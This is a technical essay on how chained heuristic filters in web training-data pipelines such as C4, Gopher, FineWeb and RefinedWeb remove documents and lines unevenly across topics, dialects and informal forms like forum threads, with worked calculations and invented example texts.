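| FineWeb's pipeline, 2026 sample | Documents | 33 |
| C4's pipeline, 2026 sample | Documents | 47 |

The 14-point difference between the two document rates for C4 is weak evidence that the web has become cleaner since 2019. Zhang and colleagues extracted the text differently, and deduplication can find few copies among 1,904 pages but finds many in a full crawl. The 2026 rates are therefore probably higher than either pipeline would produce at full scale.

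The document retention rate doesn't account for the lines that C4 deletes from surviving pages, so C4's higher rate in 2026 also doesn't mean that its pipeline preserved more text than FineWeb's. In the 2019 figures, the share of documents kept by the same rules was three times the share of tokens kept.

Olmo 3 is missing from the table because its English filter ran so late that the number of English pages entering the pipeline is unknown. Estimating its removal rate requires an English share from another source. If 49% of the pool was English, as in RefinedWeb, the rules kept about 31% of the English documents. If it was 28%, the share that Zhang and colleagues report for their 2026 sample, they kept about 54%. Olmo 3's rules removed a larger share of English documents than either pipeline in the 2026 test under the first assumption, and a smaller share than both under the second.

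## Calculating what a chain of rules does to a group

The figure an auditor needs for a group is its joint survival, S, the share of its documents that pass all the rules together. Published reports seldom give it. They more often give marginal removal rates, which come from running each rule alone. A reader can turn these into a prediction by multiplying the pass rates. If the marginal removal rates are f₁, f₂ and so on up to fₙ, the product of marginals is

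P = (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

P equals S if failing one rule is independent of failing the others. The dependence ratio, D = S/P, measures the departure from independence. D is above 1 when the same documents tend to fail several rules. More documents then survive than would under independence, because a cascade can remove each document only once. When different documents tend to fail each rule, fewer survive and D is below 1.

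Since S = P × D for every group, dividing group B's survival by group A's gives

S_B / S_A = (P_B / P_A) × (D_B / D_A)

The left side is the survival ratio. P_B / P_A is the ratio an auditor would predict from single-rule rates, and D_B / D_A is the correction. Treating the rules as independent understates the skew against a disadvantaged group when D_B is below D_A and overstates it when D_B is above D_A. The common claim that independence understates the skew is therefore true only in the first case. If both groups have the same D, its size doesn't affect the ratio. For example, if D is 1.3 for both, P is far too low for each group, but the predicted ratio is still exact.

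### Equal failure rates, unequal survival

Suppose two rules each fail 20% of the pages in each of two groups, A and B. The rules fail the same pages in group A but different pages in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fail rule 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Fail rule 2 | 20% | 20% |
| Fail both | 20% | 0% |
| Joint survival, S | 80% | 60% |
| Product of marginals, P | 64% | 64% |
| Dependence ratio, D | 1.25 | 0.94 |

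The true survival ratio between the groups is 0.75, but an audit that tests one rule at a time finds no difference between them, so multiplying the per-rule ratios gives 1.

Researchers on algorithmic fairness have studied the same problem in hiring, lending and advertising. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved that classifiers that are each fair alone can form an unfair system, and that seemingly unfair ones can form a fair system. They conclude that testing components separately cannot show whether the whole system is fair. Most of their proofs concern fairness between similar individuals, but they extend the results to groups.

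An example from Dwork and Ilvento suggests where differences in overlap come from. In a uniform group, every member has a 75% chance of passing a test. In a mixed group, half the members always pass and half have a 50% chance, so the group also passes at 75%. The uniform group does better in their example, where applicants need only one success in two attempts, but the mixed group does better in a cascade that requires passing every test. After two tests, 56% of the uniform group remains (0.75 × 0.75), compared with 62.5% of the mixed group (the average of 100% and 25%). The tests are independent for each member, but D is 1.11 in the mixed group because all the failures come from its weaker half.

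A dialect label that covers both careful essays and keyword spam might behave like the mixed group. Forum threads that all score close to several filter thresholds might behave like the uniform group, and would then lose more pages even if each filter, taken alone, removed the same share of both groups.

Running the rules in sequence reveals the difference in the table. After rule 1, 80 of every 100 pages remain in each group. Rule 2 then passes all 80 of group A's pages and 60 of group B's, so its pass rates among the remaining pages are 100% and 75%. Multiplying these rates by the 80% from rule 1 gives the correct survival rates of 80% and 60%. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) derives for a two-stage hiring process that the ratios between groups at each stage multiply exactly, provided that the second-stage rate counts only the people who passed the first stage and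 that both stages are judged on the same set of qualified people.

In their worked example, a firm interviews 20 of 100 applicants and hires 2. Tripling the minority's chances relative to the majority's gives the same expected hires whether the firm does it at the interview or at the final decision.

Conditional rates therefore give the right total, but, like first-failure counts, they depend on the order of the rules. In the table's example, they attribute the whole disparity to whichever rule runs second.

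### Bounds when only the marginal rates are known

Marginal rates do limit what S can be:

1 − (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) ≤ S ≤ the lowest single pass rate

The upper bound holds because no more pages can survive the cascade than survive its strictest rule. S reaches it when every page that fails any rule also fails the strictest one. S reaches the lower bound when no page fails more than one rule, so each failure removes another page. If the failure rates add up to more than 100%, the lower bound is zero.

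In the example above, the bounds are 60% and 80%, and one group is at each bound. The range widens quickly as rules are added. Ten rules that each fail 5% of a group could leave anywhere from 50% to 95% of it, while multiplying the pass rates gives about 60%.

The lowest possible survival ratio is B's lower bound divided by A's upper bound, and the highest is B's upper bound divided by A's lower bound. If each of ten rules has a 5% removal rate for both groups, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.9, so the marginal rates alone are not enough to tell which group was worse off.

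### The Gopher rules on ten million websites

Lucy and colleagues ran the Gopher rules on one page from each of 10.3 million websites. They published each rule's removal rate and the total removed, so the multiplication can be checked. They report the repetition tests as one rule. The last two columns below are calculated from their rates.

| Rule | Pages that fail it | Product of marginals so far | Lower bound so far |
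|---|---|---|---|
| Document length | 20.147% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Mean word length | 0.942% | 79.1% | 78.9% |
| Symbols per word | 0.135% | 79.0% | 78.8% |
| Bullet points | 0.039% | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Lines ending in an ellipsis | 1.083% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
| Words with a letter | 3.529% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| Stop words | 9.723% | 68.0% | 64.4% |
| Repetition | 13.361% | 58.9% | 51.0% |

Multiplying the published rates predicts that 59% of pages survive. The bounds are 51% and 80%, and the length rule sets the upper one. Lucy and colleagues report actual removal rates of 28.3% for the 7.7 million organisations and 25.9% for the 2.6 million individuals. Weighted by number, these give 27.7% removed and 72.3% kept, so D is 0.723/0.589, or 1.23. The predicted removal rate of 41% is about 1.5 times the actual rate.

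The overlap can be measured as failures per removed page. The eight rates add up to 49 failures per 100 pages, and those failures fall on 27.7 pages, so a removed page fails 1.8 rules on average. If the rules were independent, the average would be 1.2. The seven rules other than document length have rates that add up to 28.8%, but together they remove only 7.5% of all pages beyond those that fail on length.

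Short pages probably explain much of this. A thirty-word page is less likely than a longer one to contain two of Gopher's eight stop words, and one repeated phrase can fill a large part of it, so it can fail the length, stop-word and repetition filters at once.

P also depends on how finely the rules are divided, but S does not. The repetition row combines eleven thresholds. If all eleven rejected the same 13.4% of pages, listing them separately would multiply eleven factors of 0.866 and give a predicted pass rate of 21% for the repetition tests, instead of the actual 87%. D can be compared between groups only if it is calculated from the same list of rules for both.

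### Whether independence understates the skew

Lucy and colleagues sorted the websites into 50 topics. For the ten topics that lost the most pages and the ten that lost the fewest, their table lists the total removed and the failure rates on the three rules that affected the most pages. Those rules were document length, repetition and stop words for all twenty topics. Fashion lost the most, with failure rates of 33%, 25% and 20% on those rules and 47% of its pages removed by the full set. Law lost the least, with rates of 13%, 9% and 5% and a total of 19%. The table also compares organisations with individuals, for whom all eight rates are available.

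| | P | S | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion (three rules in P) | 0.40 | 0.53 | 1.32 |
| Law (three rules in P) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.08 |
| Organisations (eight rules in P) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 1.23 |
| Individuals (eight rules in P) | 0.62 | 0.74 | 1.20 |

If the filters acted independently, a fashion page would be 0.53 times as likely to survive as a law page. The observed ratio is 0.65, so assuming independence overstates the skew. If the pool held equal numbers of fashion and law pages, fashion would make up 40% of those kept, not the 35% predicted under independence. The assumption also overstates the skew for organisations, but by less, with a predicted ratio of 0.94 and an observed ratio of 0.97.

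For law and fashion, P leaves out five of the eight rules that S reflects. This omission can't plausibly reverse the result, because the five rules would have to cut law's predicted survival by more than 18% while leaving fashion's unchanged, and their failure rates across the whole sample add up to less than 6%. Rounding in the published figures is also too small to close the gap.

Other pairs of topics show the same pattern. The same calculation gives a D between 1.17 and 1.32 for each of the ten most filtered topics, and between 1.08 and 1.13 for each of the ten least filtered. Assuming independence therefore overstates the skew in all 100 pairings of a topic from one list with a topic from the other.

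There is a general reason to expect this. For two rules with failure rates f₁ and f₂, and a correlation r between failing one and failing the other,

D = 1 + r × √( f₁f₂ / ((1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)) )

If both rules fail the same share f of the group, this simplifies to D = 1 + r × f/(1 − f). When the correlation r is positive, D rises with f. If r is 0.5 in two groups, and each rule fails 10% of group A and 30% of group B, D is 1.06 for A and 1.21 for B. Assuming independence gives a ratio of B's survival rate to A's of 0.60, but the true ratio is 0.70. With A's correlation still at 0.5, assuming independence would understate B's disadvantage only if B's correlation were below 0.13.

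When rules overlap about equally in both groups, multiplication overstates the loss of the group that fails more. The common claim requires either that the disadvantaged group's failures overlap much less than the other group's, or that the rules tend to remove different pages in both groups, which makes r negative and pushes D down as failure rates rise. A group whose pages fail many rules at once loses less than multiplication suggests, because the failures overlap.

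Multiplication works well when groups are compared by removal rate instead of survival rate. It predicts that the rules remove organisations' pages 1.09 times as often as individuals' pages, which matches the observed figure. For fashion and law, it predicts a ratio of 2.4 and the observed ratio is 2.5, a difference within rounding error. The predicted removal rates are too high, but by nearly the same factor for both groups in each comparison, so the errors nearly cancel in the ratio. An auditor who wants to know the make-up of the training set still needs the survival ratio, because survival determines each group's share of the set.

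### Cascades with little overlap

The Gopher rules may overlap more than most. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, added three document rules to the C4 and Gopher rules. They discard a document if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicate lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Tested separately, the rules removed 10.14%, 12.47% and 3.73% of tokens. The formulas work for tokens as well as documents here because each rule keeps or discards all of a document's tokens together.

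Multiplication predicts a loss of 24.3%, but the three rules together removed about 22%, so D is only 1.03. (An appendix gives 3.37% for the short-line rule at that threshold, which would lower the prediction to 24.0%.) The rules ran on text that had already passed Gopher's filters, so these are not strictly marginal rates, and any pages that would have failed both sets of rules were already gone. That may partly explain why D is so close to 1.

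Penedo and colleagues give similar figures for the C4 rules they kept. Applied separately, the curly-bracket rule removed 2.8% of tokens, the length rule removed 4.3%, and the rules on "lorem ipsum", JavaScript and policy phrases each removed less than 0.5%. Multiplication predicts a total loss of between 7.0% and 8.4%, depending on the exact rates for the last three rules, and the observed loss was about 7%. Neither set of figures is broken down by register or dialect, so the FineWeb results show how well multiplication predicts the total loss but give no evidence about skew.

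For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues measured overlap directly on tens of millions of documents. They compared families of filters, including the Gopher rules, deduplication, and filters for hate speech and personal information, and found generally low correlations. The Gopher rules correlated negatively with deduplication, most strongly in the text least like Wikipedia. There, the Gopher rules remove many random strings, which deduplication misses because they rarely have copies elsewhere. Together, the two filters remove more than multiplying their separate pass rates would predict. This supports the claim that assuming independence understates the total loss, which is different from the claim about groups.

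A strict toxicity threshold, which removed 29% to 35% of the text, generally gave better models than a permissive one, which removed 5.5% to 7.3%. Soldaini and colleagues still chose the permissive threshold because the filters overlapped so little that the combined losses would otherwise have left the dataset short of its target size.

Two filters can have a low correlation even when they remove many of the same documents. If one rule fails 1% of pages and another fails 20%, the correlation can't exceed 0.20, even if every page that fails the first also fails the second. An auditor with only a chart of correlations also needs the failure rates to calculate D.

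### Three assumptions that people call independence

When a report says that it treats filters as independent, it may mean any of three things, and each leads to a different error.

A calculation may assume that failure does not depend on group, so that the pool's failure rates apply to everyone. The predicted survival ratio is then always 1, which hides any skew. This assumption overestimates survival for groups that fail more often than average and underestimates it for groups that fail less often. Applying the overall 72% survival rate from the Gopher test to every topic would overestimate fashion's survival by 19 percentage points and underestimate law's by 9.

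*CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a recent pipeline for web training data, reports that Gopher's thresholds were set on general web text and systematically remove too much specialist content. The pipeline's builders dropped five rules, adjusted the thresholds of three others that removed too much scientific and technical text, and let documents labelled as mathematics, science or code skip the heuristic rules. The assumption can sometimes hold, however. When Soldaini and colleagues sorted Dolma's web text into three bands by its similarity to Wikipedia, their heuristic rules left the proportions of the bands unchanged, so the survival ratio between bands was about 1.

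The second possible meaning is that, within each group, failing one rule is independent of failing another. An auditor could then use P in place of S. P is too low for a group if D is above 1, as it is for all twenty topics in the Gopher test, and too high if D is below 1. As the formula shows, the resulting survival ratio can be too high or too low.

D for the whole pool can't settle this, because combining groups with different failure rates creates overlap. Suppose two rules each pass 90% of one group and 50% of another, independently within each group. In a pool with equal numbers from both, each rule passes 70%, so P is 49%. Actual survival is the average of 81% and 25%, or 53%. D is therefore 1.08 for the pool, although it is exactly 1 for each group. Mixing topics may account for some of the 1.23 for the Gopher rules, but not all of it, because the rules also overlap within individual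 topics.

Finally, rates measured on raw text may be wrong for text that an earlier step has edited. They overestimate how much text passes minimums, such as those for length or number of sentences, and can underestimate how much passes limits on repetition.

*mOSCAR* (2024), on a multilingual corpus of text and images, describes an extreme case. Its pipeline first deletes text nodes (the stretches of text between a page's HTML tags) of 10 bytes or less, which removes 55% of nodes on average. It then removes documents with fewer than five nodes or fewer than 300 characters, which eliminates 70.6% of documents. Counting nodes in the original pages would have predicted a smaller loss. The paper does not give the removal rate for unedited pages, so the share of the 70.6% that the deletions caused is unknown.

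*Olmo 3* describes its heuristic filters as commutative, meaning their order does not affect the result, but swapping its line removals and sentence rules could change which pages survive.

Raw rates can also become outdated when no step edits the text, if a filter's decision depends on which other documents are still in the pool. A quality classifier that keeps the top tenth of the remaining pages works this way, and so does deduplication. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies selection processes in which later decisions depend on who is left. It shows that the resulting unfairness can be arbitrarily large with only two stages, and that naive auditing does not detect it. A heuristic rule with a fixed threshold avoids this problem as long as no earlier step changes the text.

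Editing can also push S outside the bounds. Suppose every forum thread in a sample has at least five sentences, and a line filter then deletes enough unpunctuated replies to leave 30% of the threads with fewer. On the raw text, the five-sentence rule fails no threads and the line filter discards no whole documents, so P and both bounds are 100%, but S is 70%. The line filter caused all the failures on the five-sentence rule, but the D of 0.7 could be misread as evidence that the two rules remove different pages.

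## Tracing line deletion in dialogue and informal text

C4's line-deletion rules can leave a conversation in the corpus with half its replies missing, or shorten it so much that a later rule discards the rest. Twelve lines of forum text show how this happens.

### How the C4 script treats a page

The Dutch adaptation of the cleaning script, which uses the thresholds from Raffel and colleagues (2020), checks the blocklist before it deletes any lines, so a banned word removes the whole page even if it appears in a reply that the line rules would have deleted. The script then deletes lines that lack end punctuation or have fewer than three words, and discards the page if fewer than five sentences remain. Otherwise, it joins the remaining lines into one document without marking the gaps.

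The line rules never look at neighbouring lines, so they can't tell that a two-word line answers the question above it.

### A forum thread of twelve lines

In this invented thread, the odd-numbered posts come from someone with a broken washing machine and the even-numbered ones from people trying to help.

| Post | Line | Text | Words | 2020 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Washer stops mid cycle and won't drain | 7 | Delete, no end mark |
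| 1 | 2 | Has anyone fixed this without calling a repairman? | 8 | Keep |
| 2 | 3 | what kind is it | 4 | Delete, no end mark |
| 3 | 4 | front loader, six years old | 5 | Delete, no end mark |
| 4 | 5 | Did you check the filter? | 5 | Keep |
| 5 | 6 | yeah its clean | 3 | Delete, no end mark |
| 6 | 7 | Then it's probably the pump. | 5 | Keep |
| 7 | 8 | how do I test it | 5 | Delete, no end mark |
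| 8 | 9 | Unplug it first! | 3 | Keep |
| 8 | 10 | then turn the pump wheel by hand, if it sticks theres something in it | 14 | Delete, no end mark |
| 9 | 11 | it was a sock lol | 5 | Delete, no end mark |
| 9 | 12 | Thanks! | 1 | Delete, too short |

Four lines remain, with one sentence each. The script requires at least five sentences, so it discards the page. This is an induced failure, because the original page would have passed. The script counts at least one sentence per line, so it would have found twelve. Counting only sentences with an end mark would still have given five, including "Thanks!".

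The 2023 thresholds (five words per line, three sentences per page) also delete "Unplug it first!", but they keep the page, which now consists of the request for help, the question about the filter and the diagnosis. They delete the owner's reply that the filter was clean, which is the reason for suspecting the pump. A model that used this page would be trained on an exchange in which someone asks about a filter and then blames the pump without waiting for an answer.

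Changing only the punctuation gives different results:

| Version of the thread | 2020 rules | 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 4 lines left, page discarded | 3 lines left, page kept |
| Full stop added after "it was a sock lol" | 5 lines left, page kept | 4 lines left, page kept |
| End mark on every line | 11 lines left, page kept | 8 lines left, page kept |

The 2020 rules keep or delete the page depending on a single full stop. Fully punctuating the text preserves nearly all of it, but the 2023 rules still delete short turns, including the owner's "yeah its clean." and the warning to unplug the machine. The instruction to turn the pump wheel by hand stays.

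A page that passes C4's filters can still fail a later one because C4 deleted some of its lines. With the one added full stop, the thread keeps 26 of its 65 words, below Gopher's minimum of 50. Soldaini and colleagues applied the Gopher rules to C4 text for Dolma, so those rules would have removed this thread.

### RefinedWeb's line corrections and the 5% limit

Penedo and colleagues wrote RefinedWeb's line rules after inspecting pages by hand. The rules delete lines that are mostly capitals, contain only digits or a single word, or are counters. In lines of ten words or fewer, they also cut stock phrases, such as "sign-in" at the start or "Read more..." at the end. They don't check for end punctuation. The 5% limit applies to the share of a page's words that are in flagged lines.

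In the washing machine thread, these rules flag only the line "Thanks!", which is one of 65 words, or 1.5%. They keep the other eleven lines, including every question and its answer. They remove far less of this kind of text than C4's rules do.

But a 65-word page stays within the 5% limit only if its flagged lines contain no more than three words. If the helper had typed the warning as "UNPLUG IT FIRST!", the flagged lines would contain four words, or 6.2%, and the filter would remove the whole thread. Interviews have a similar problem when each speaker's name is on its own line. If the names are one word each, they make up more than 5% of the page whenever the turns average fewer than 19 words.

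Because of the 5% limit, the "line-wise corrections" remove text mostly by discarding whole pages. They removed 22.59% of the tokens that reached them, but no surviving page can have lost more than about 5% of its text. If shares of words and tokens are roughly equal, the discarded pages must have held at least 18.5% of those tokens, which is more than four-fifths of the loss.

The pipeline in *FLUX* sets a similar limit of 5% of a page's tokens. In one test, adding line cleaning and further document tests to a document-level filter cut the yield from 23.4 billion tokens to 21.0 billion, because the losses added up. The final version kept 16.4% more than the document-level filter, but it also dropped C4's blocklist and added new line rules, so the gain can't be attributed to line deletion alone.

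### Forms of writing at risk

The C4 rules treat a line as a unit of prose. In many kinds of writing, a line break has another function.

| Form | Why its lines fail the C4 rules | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Chat turns | Sending the message marks its end, so writers skip the full stop, and many replies are one or two words | Questions and the more formal messages |
| Verse and lyrics | Lines break in mid-sentence | The last line of each stanza |
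| Captions | Many are noun phrases | The article without its captions |
| Recipes | Ingredient lines have no end mark | The method without the quantities |
| Lists | Items are often single words, and the sentence that introduces them ends in a colon | Any full sentences around the list |
| Transcripts | A speaker's name on its own line ends in a colon or nothing | Speech without speakers |

C4 can keep a poem but delete most of its lines. If a poem has five four-line stanzas, each punctuated as a single sentence, C4 keeps only the last line of each stanza, counts five sentences, and accepts the result as a document. It discards a poem with four such stanzas because only four sentences remain.

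Other line rules affect some of the same forms. *Olmo 3* describes removing lines or paragraphs with too many digits, which could include timestamps in a transcript. *From Data to Device*, published in July 2026, describes a German filter that discards repetitive lines, which may well include a song's chorus.

Builders sometimes apply harsh length rules even to sources they chose for their dialogue. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) uses CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of parents talking with their children. Its preprocessing strips the speaker tags and discards every utterance of fewer than seven words. Only three of the twelve lines in the washing machine thread have seven or more words. The order of the two steps also matters if the program splits text at white space, because the tag then counts as a word and a six-word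 utterance passes if its length is checked before the tag is removed.

Deduplication can also remove individual lines from a page. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes an aggressive filter for repeated lines. Manual checks showed that the filter removed menus and cookie warnings, but also "frequent high-quality text". Stock replies and well-known lyrics are likely examples. Meta kept the filter because it improved the models.

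RefinedWeb's final step joins all documents into one long sequence and removes every copy of any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once. If a forum reply quotes a long earlier post in full, this step may therefore delete both the quotation and the original.

### The cost of the punctuation rule

While building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues tested C4's punctuation rule on text that came from the same crawl as C4 and had already passed the Gopher rules and deduplication. The rule removed about 30% of the tokens, while the other C4 rules they tested removed about 7% combined.

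The rule marked 22.73% of characters in Dolma, where the text had also been partly cleaned. CCNet had already removed about 70% of paragraphs, and with them much of the easy boilerplate. Soldaini and colleagues define a paragraph as any span of text that ends in a line break, so it is effectively the same unit as C4's line. Neither figure measures how much of the deleted text was worth keeping, but both make it hard to argue that the rule mostly removes menus.

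Since the rule did improve benchmark scores, Penedo and colleagues looked for a milder version. They compared more than 50 statistics between two versions of a 2013 crawl, one of which they had found to be worse, with more ads, keyword lists and badly formatted text. Pages on which very few lines ended in punctuation were much more common in the worse version, and they set FineWeb's cut-off of 12% punctuated lines where the two distributions diverged. Unlike C4's rule, theirs deletes no lines from the pages it keeps.

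The replacement removed 10.14% of the text that remained after the other C4 rules had removed 7%. That is about 9.4% of the text before those rules were applied, less than a third of the 30% that C4's rule removed from the same text.

FineWeb's rule keeps the most text that C4's would delete on pages that mix prose with other kinds of line. Suppose a recipe has 30 lines of headings and ingredients, none ending in punctuation, and five punctuated lines of instructions. FineWeb would keep the whole page because 14% of its lines end in punctuation, while C4 would keep only the instructions. Both rules remove all of a song or chat log that has no end punctuation. The method for choosing FineWeb's threshold can't distinguish such a page from a keyword list, because both have the same low share of punctuated lines.

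The washing machine thread passes this test easily, since five of its twelve lines end in punctuation. But FineWeb would discard it under the short-line rule, because nine of the twelve lines (75%) have fewer than 30 characters and the limit is 67%. Neither result would change if C4's word minimum removed "Thanks!" first. The short-line rule removed just 3.73% of tokens overall, so an auditor who looked only at totals might overlook it.

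Limits on line breaks may exclude even more of these forms. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* includes both FineWeb thresholds and a separate limit on the ratio of line breaks. In its table, the line-break limit accounts for about 4.6 times as many removals as the punctuation threshold. The order of the rules may explain part of this difference, but a limit on line breaks is an obvious threat to verse and chat.

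### Line filters that use language models

A language model can judge a line by its content instead of how it ends. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label 328,472 lines from 20,000 FineWeb documents. Their definition of good text explicitly includes the core text of forum posts, interviews and recipes. The model could label a line clean or create a new label for its problem. The team checked, pruned and grouped the 547 labels it created.

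| Category | Share of lines |
|---|---|
| Clean | 86.24% |
| Formatting, style and errors | 4.00% |
| Bibliographical references | 2.67% |
| Promotion and spam | 2.23% |
| Contact and identification details | 1.19% |
| Navigation and interface | 1.01% |
| Technical specifications and metadata | 1.00% |
| Legal and administrative text | 0.91% |
| Offensive or inappropriate content | 0.74% |

Most of these categories cover boilerplate that few people would miss. The largest category is more worrying for informal writing because it covers grammatical errors and incomplete sentences. In the washing machine thread, "front loader, six years old" is an incomplete sentence and "yeah its clean" lacks an apostrophe. But small lapses don't always count against a line, since one of the highest-scoring lines in the dataset begins with a lower-case letter.

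GPT-4o mini also sometimes treated mild expressions such as "shut up" as toxic, and Henriksson and colleagues corrected for some of this by hand. Two people who checked 726 lines agreed with the model's labels fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.70, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect.

Labelling every line with a large model would be expensive, so the team trained a small classifier on GPT-4o mini's labels. GPT-4o mini received up to 15 consecutive lines at a time, but the classifier processes each line alone. It would have to score a reply like "yeah its clean" without the question it answers, much as C4 does.

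The classifier gives each line a probability of being clean. A cut-off of 0.50 removes 8% of lines, and a cut-off of 0.90 removes 25%. GPT-4o mini, the larger model, flagged only 14% of lines in the sample. If the full dataset is similar, it would have called at least 11 of the 25 percentage points removed at 0.90 clean, or 44% of the deletions, so an auditor should check the cut-off as carefully as the labels.

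### Measuring partial erasure in kept pages

Document counts don't show when filters remove only some of a page's lines. To find these deletions, an auditor can number and save each line of the extracted text before the filters run, then check which lines remain. For C4, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* provides an unfiltered version, whose pages can serve as the "before" text once the auditor has matched them to the filtered pages by URL.

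Consider the version of the washing machine thread that survives the 2020 rules because of one added full stop:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Characters kept | 137 of 323 (42%) |
| Posts with any text left | 5 of 9 |
| Posts kept whole | 2 of 9 |
| Questions kept together with their direct answers | 0 of 3 |
| Question–answer pairs with only one side left | 2 of 3 |

No exchange on this page survives intact, although about half of the characters remain. One question is missing its answer, and another answer is missing its question and most of its own text. The third pair is gone entirely, which is arguably less harmful because it leaves no misleading fragment.

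A person has to mark the posts and pairs in the original text, at least for a sample. A program that searched for question marks would miss two of the three answered questions in this thread, because they have none. The same person should mark menus, counters and other boilerplate, and leave them out of the calculation. Otherwise the calculation would count their correct removal as lost text.

To compare groups, it helps to split the loss in two:

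share of a group's text kept = A × R

A is the share of the group's original text on pages that survived, and R is the share of the text on those pages that the filters kept. If A is 90% and R is 50%, the group keeps 45% of its text, the same as if A were 50% and R were 90%. If all pages were the same length, the document survival rates would be 90% and 50%, so counting documents would make the first case look much better. A group's R also depends heavily on its longest pages, so an auditor should report the median page's retention and the share of pages that lost more than half their text.

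For the RefinedWeb line corrections, R can't fall below about 95%, so almost all the loss is in A. An auditor who examined only the finished corpus would find its conversations nearly intact and couldn't see the ones the 5% limit had removed.

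## Finding the text that document rules reject

Gopher's document rules discard whole pages, leaving no trace of those pages in the finished corpus. To see what the rules reject, an auditor has to rerun them on the unfiltered pool and read a sample of the pages that fail. This is easier if the auditor knows roughly what each rule tends to remove by mistake.

Two short invented passages illustrate the problem. One is a note about cooking in Jamaican Creole, spelled as someone might type it online:

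> Mi granny teach mi fi cook rice an peas pon Sunday. Fus ting, yuh soak di peas from Saturday night. Den yuh grate di coconut an squeeze out di milk. Di pot haffi hot before di rice go een. Mi bredda seh im nuh hungry, but im nyam two plate same way.

In standard English, this is: "My granny taught me to cook rice and peas on Sundays. First, you soak the peas from Saturday night. Then you grate the coconut and squeeze out the milk. The pot has to be hot before the rice goes in. My brother says he isn't hungry, but he eats two plates anyway."

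The other is an entry in a software manual:

```
copy(source, target, [mode])
Copies the files in one folder (source) to another (target).
The mode can be fast, safe, or test; the default is safe.
In test mode, the program lists the files but does not copy them.
Example: copy(photos, backup, [test])
If the target is full, the program stops (error 28). Free some space, then run it again.
```

The table gives each passage's result on every Gopher rule, first with the text split at white space and then with a tokeniser that makes each punctuation mark a separate token. The word count and mean word length in the tokeniser columns exclude those marks.

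| Rule and limit | Creole, white space | Creole, tokeniser | Manual, white space | Manual, tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length: 50 to 100,000 words | 52 | 52 | 59 | 61 |
| Mean word length: 3 to 10 characters | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Hash symbols per word: at most 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ellipses per word: at most 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lines that start with a bullet: at most 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
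| Lines that end with an ellipsis: at most 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Words with a letter: at least 80% | 100% | 88% | 98% | **66%, fails** |
| Stop words: at least 2 | **0, fails** | **0, fails** | 9 | 9 |
| Repetition: 13 limits | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Each passage fails a single rule, and the manual fails only with the tokeniser.

### Stop words

According to *Scaling Language Models*, the stop-word rule is meant to remove supposedly English documents that contain no coherent English. A page must contain at least two of the words *the, be, to, of, and, that, have* and *with*. Only those exact forms count, so "is", "was", "been" and "has" do not. The sentence "She is happy because her sister has finally found a job in Leeds after six months" contains none of the eight words.

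The stop-word rule seldom rejects continuous prose, since "the" alone usually appears more than once in fifty words. It can reject pages made of noun phrases, such as "Linen dress, midi length, side pockets, machine wash cold". In Lucy and colleagues' test of the Gopher rules on ten million websites, 17% of pages from online shops failed the stop-word rule, along with 14% from photography sites and 13% from art sites, compared with only 5% from law sites. The team read random pages from heavily filtered topics and found lists of product names and specifications, on sites whose original content may have been mostly pictures. The rule treats a photographer's captions the same way as a list of dress sizes, from which a model may learn little.

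The creole passage is coherent. Its English translation contains ten of the listed stop words, but the original contains none, because the writer uses "di" for "the", "an" for "and", "fi" for "to" and "haffi" for "has to". If the writer had spelled "an" as "and" both times, the passage would contain two stop words. It would then pass in a program that counts repeats but fail in one that requires two different words. Some published code looks for the listed strings anywhere inside a word, so "before" counts as "be", but it would find only one match in this passage.

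The rule is arguably working as intended here, since Jamaican Creole is not standard English and *FineWeb2* describes missing stop words as a sign that a page has no real language in it or that the language filter has mislabelled it. But a multilingual pipeline may not take the page either. To clean up its collections for smaller languages, *FineWeb2* lists words that are common in each language and uncommon in others, and discards pages that contain none of them. The builders noticed that these lists could be too short and strict for English-based pidgins, which share much of their vocabulary with English, so they kept rejected pages whose web address included the language's name, its code or a related domain ending. That would keep a news site with "pidgin" in its address, but probably not a thread in pidgin on a general forum.

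Some builders have made the stop-word rule stricter. In NeMo Curator, NVIDIA counts only lower-case stop words in order to remove text with too many capitals. A notice typed entirely in capitals therefore scores zero, however often it contains "THE". *FLUX* keeps Gopher's minimum of two stop words and also requires stop words to make up at least 20% of a document. A long product page with a few ordinary sentences at the top can meet the minimum but fall short of 20%.

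### Words that contain a letter

The letter rule is meant to remove pages that are mostly numbers and symbols. *Scaling Language Models* requires 80% of the words to contain a letter but doesn't specify whether a comma counts as a word, which greatly affects whether technical writing passes.

A program that splits text at white space treats "copy(source," as one word, and that word contains letters. Only a string with no letters counts against the page, and the manual passage has one, the "28)." in the last line. A tokeniser splits "copy(source," into four tokens, two of them punctuation. It splits the whole passage into 91 tokens, of which 60 contain a letter, 30 are punctuation and one is a number.

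Under this second method, a page needs at least four words for every punctuation mark or number. The creole passage has 52 words and seven marks, a ratio of more than seven to one. The manual's ratio is about two to one, and it would need 124 words to pass with its 31 marks and numbers. Ordinary prose scores about 88%, so it is only about eight percentage points above the 80% limit.

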